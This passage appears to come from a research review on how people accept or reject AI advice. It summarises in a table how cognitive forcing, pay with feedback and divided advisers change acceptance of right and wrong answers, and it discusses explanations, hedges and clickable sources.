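The final table compares three changes for which both acceptance rates are available. The figures for pay and feedback come from Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment. The figures for divided advisers are averages over Tsuchiya and Baba's three tasks. They cover only cases where people initially disagreed with the majority. The rows use different measures of acceptance, so only the changes within each row are meaningful.

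| Change | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing instead of immediate advice | 72% → 67% | 64% → 48% | 8 → 19 points |
| Pay and feedback | 88% → 92% | 80% → 58% | 8 → 34 points |
| Three advisers divided instead of unanimous | 68% → 38% | 68% → 33% | 0 → 5 points |

Combining pay with feedback most clearly helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, because they accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Clickable sources did the same for people using language models. Cognitive forcing, which prompts people to think before accepting advice, also helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, but they did somewhat worse when the AI was right. The evidence for cognitive forcing comes from a 2021 study with a simulated AI. Highlighted paths helped on difficult mazes, where they made mistakes much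 easier to find.

Disagreement among advisers mostly just made people agree with the advice less often, and hedges placed at random would do the same. Ordinary explanations and clarifying questions tended to make people accept more answers, both right and wrong. People who saw several candidate answers or answered only parts of a question also corrected fewer of the model's mistakes, although they may not have been randomly assigned to those groups.
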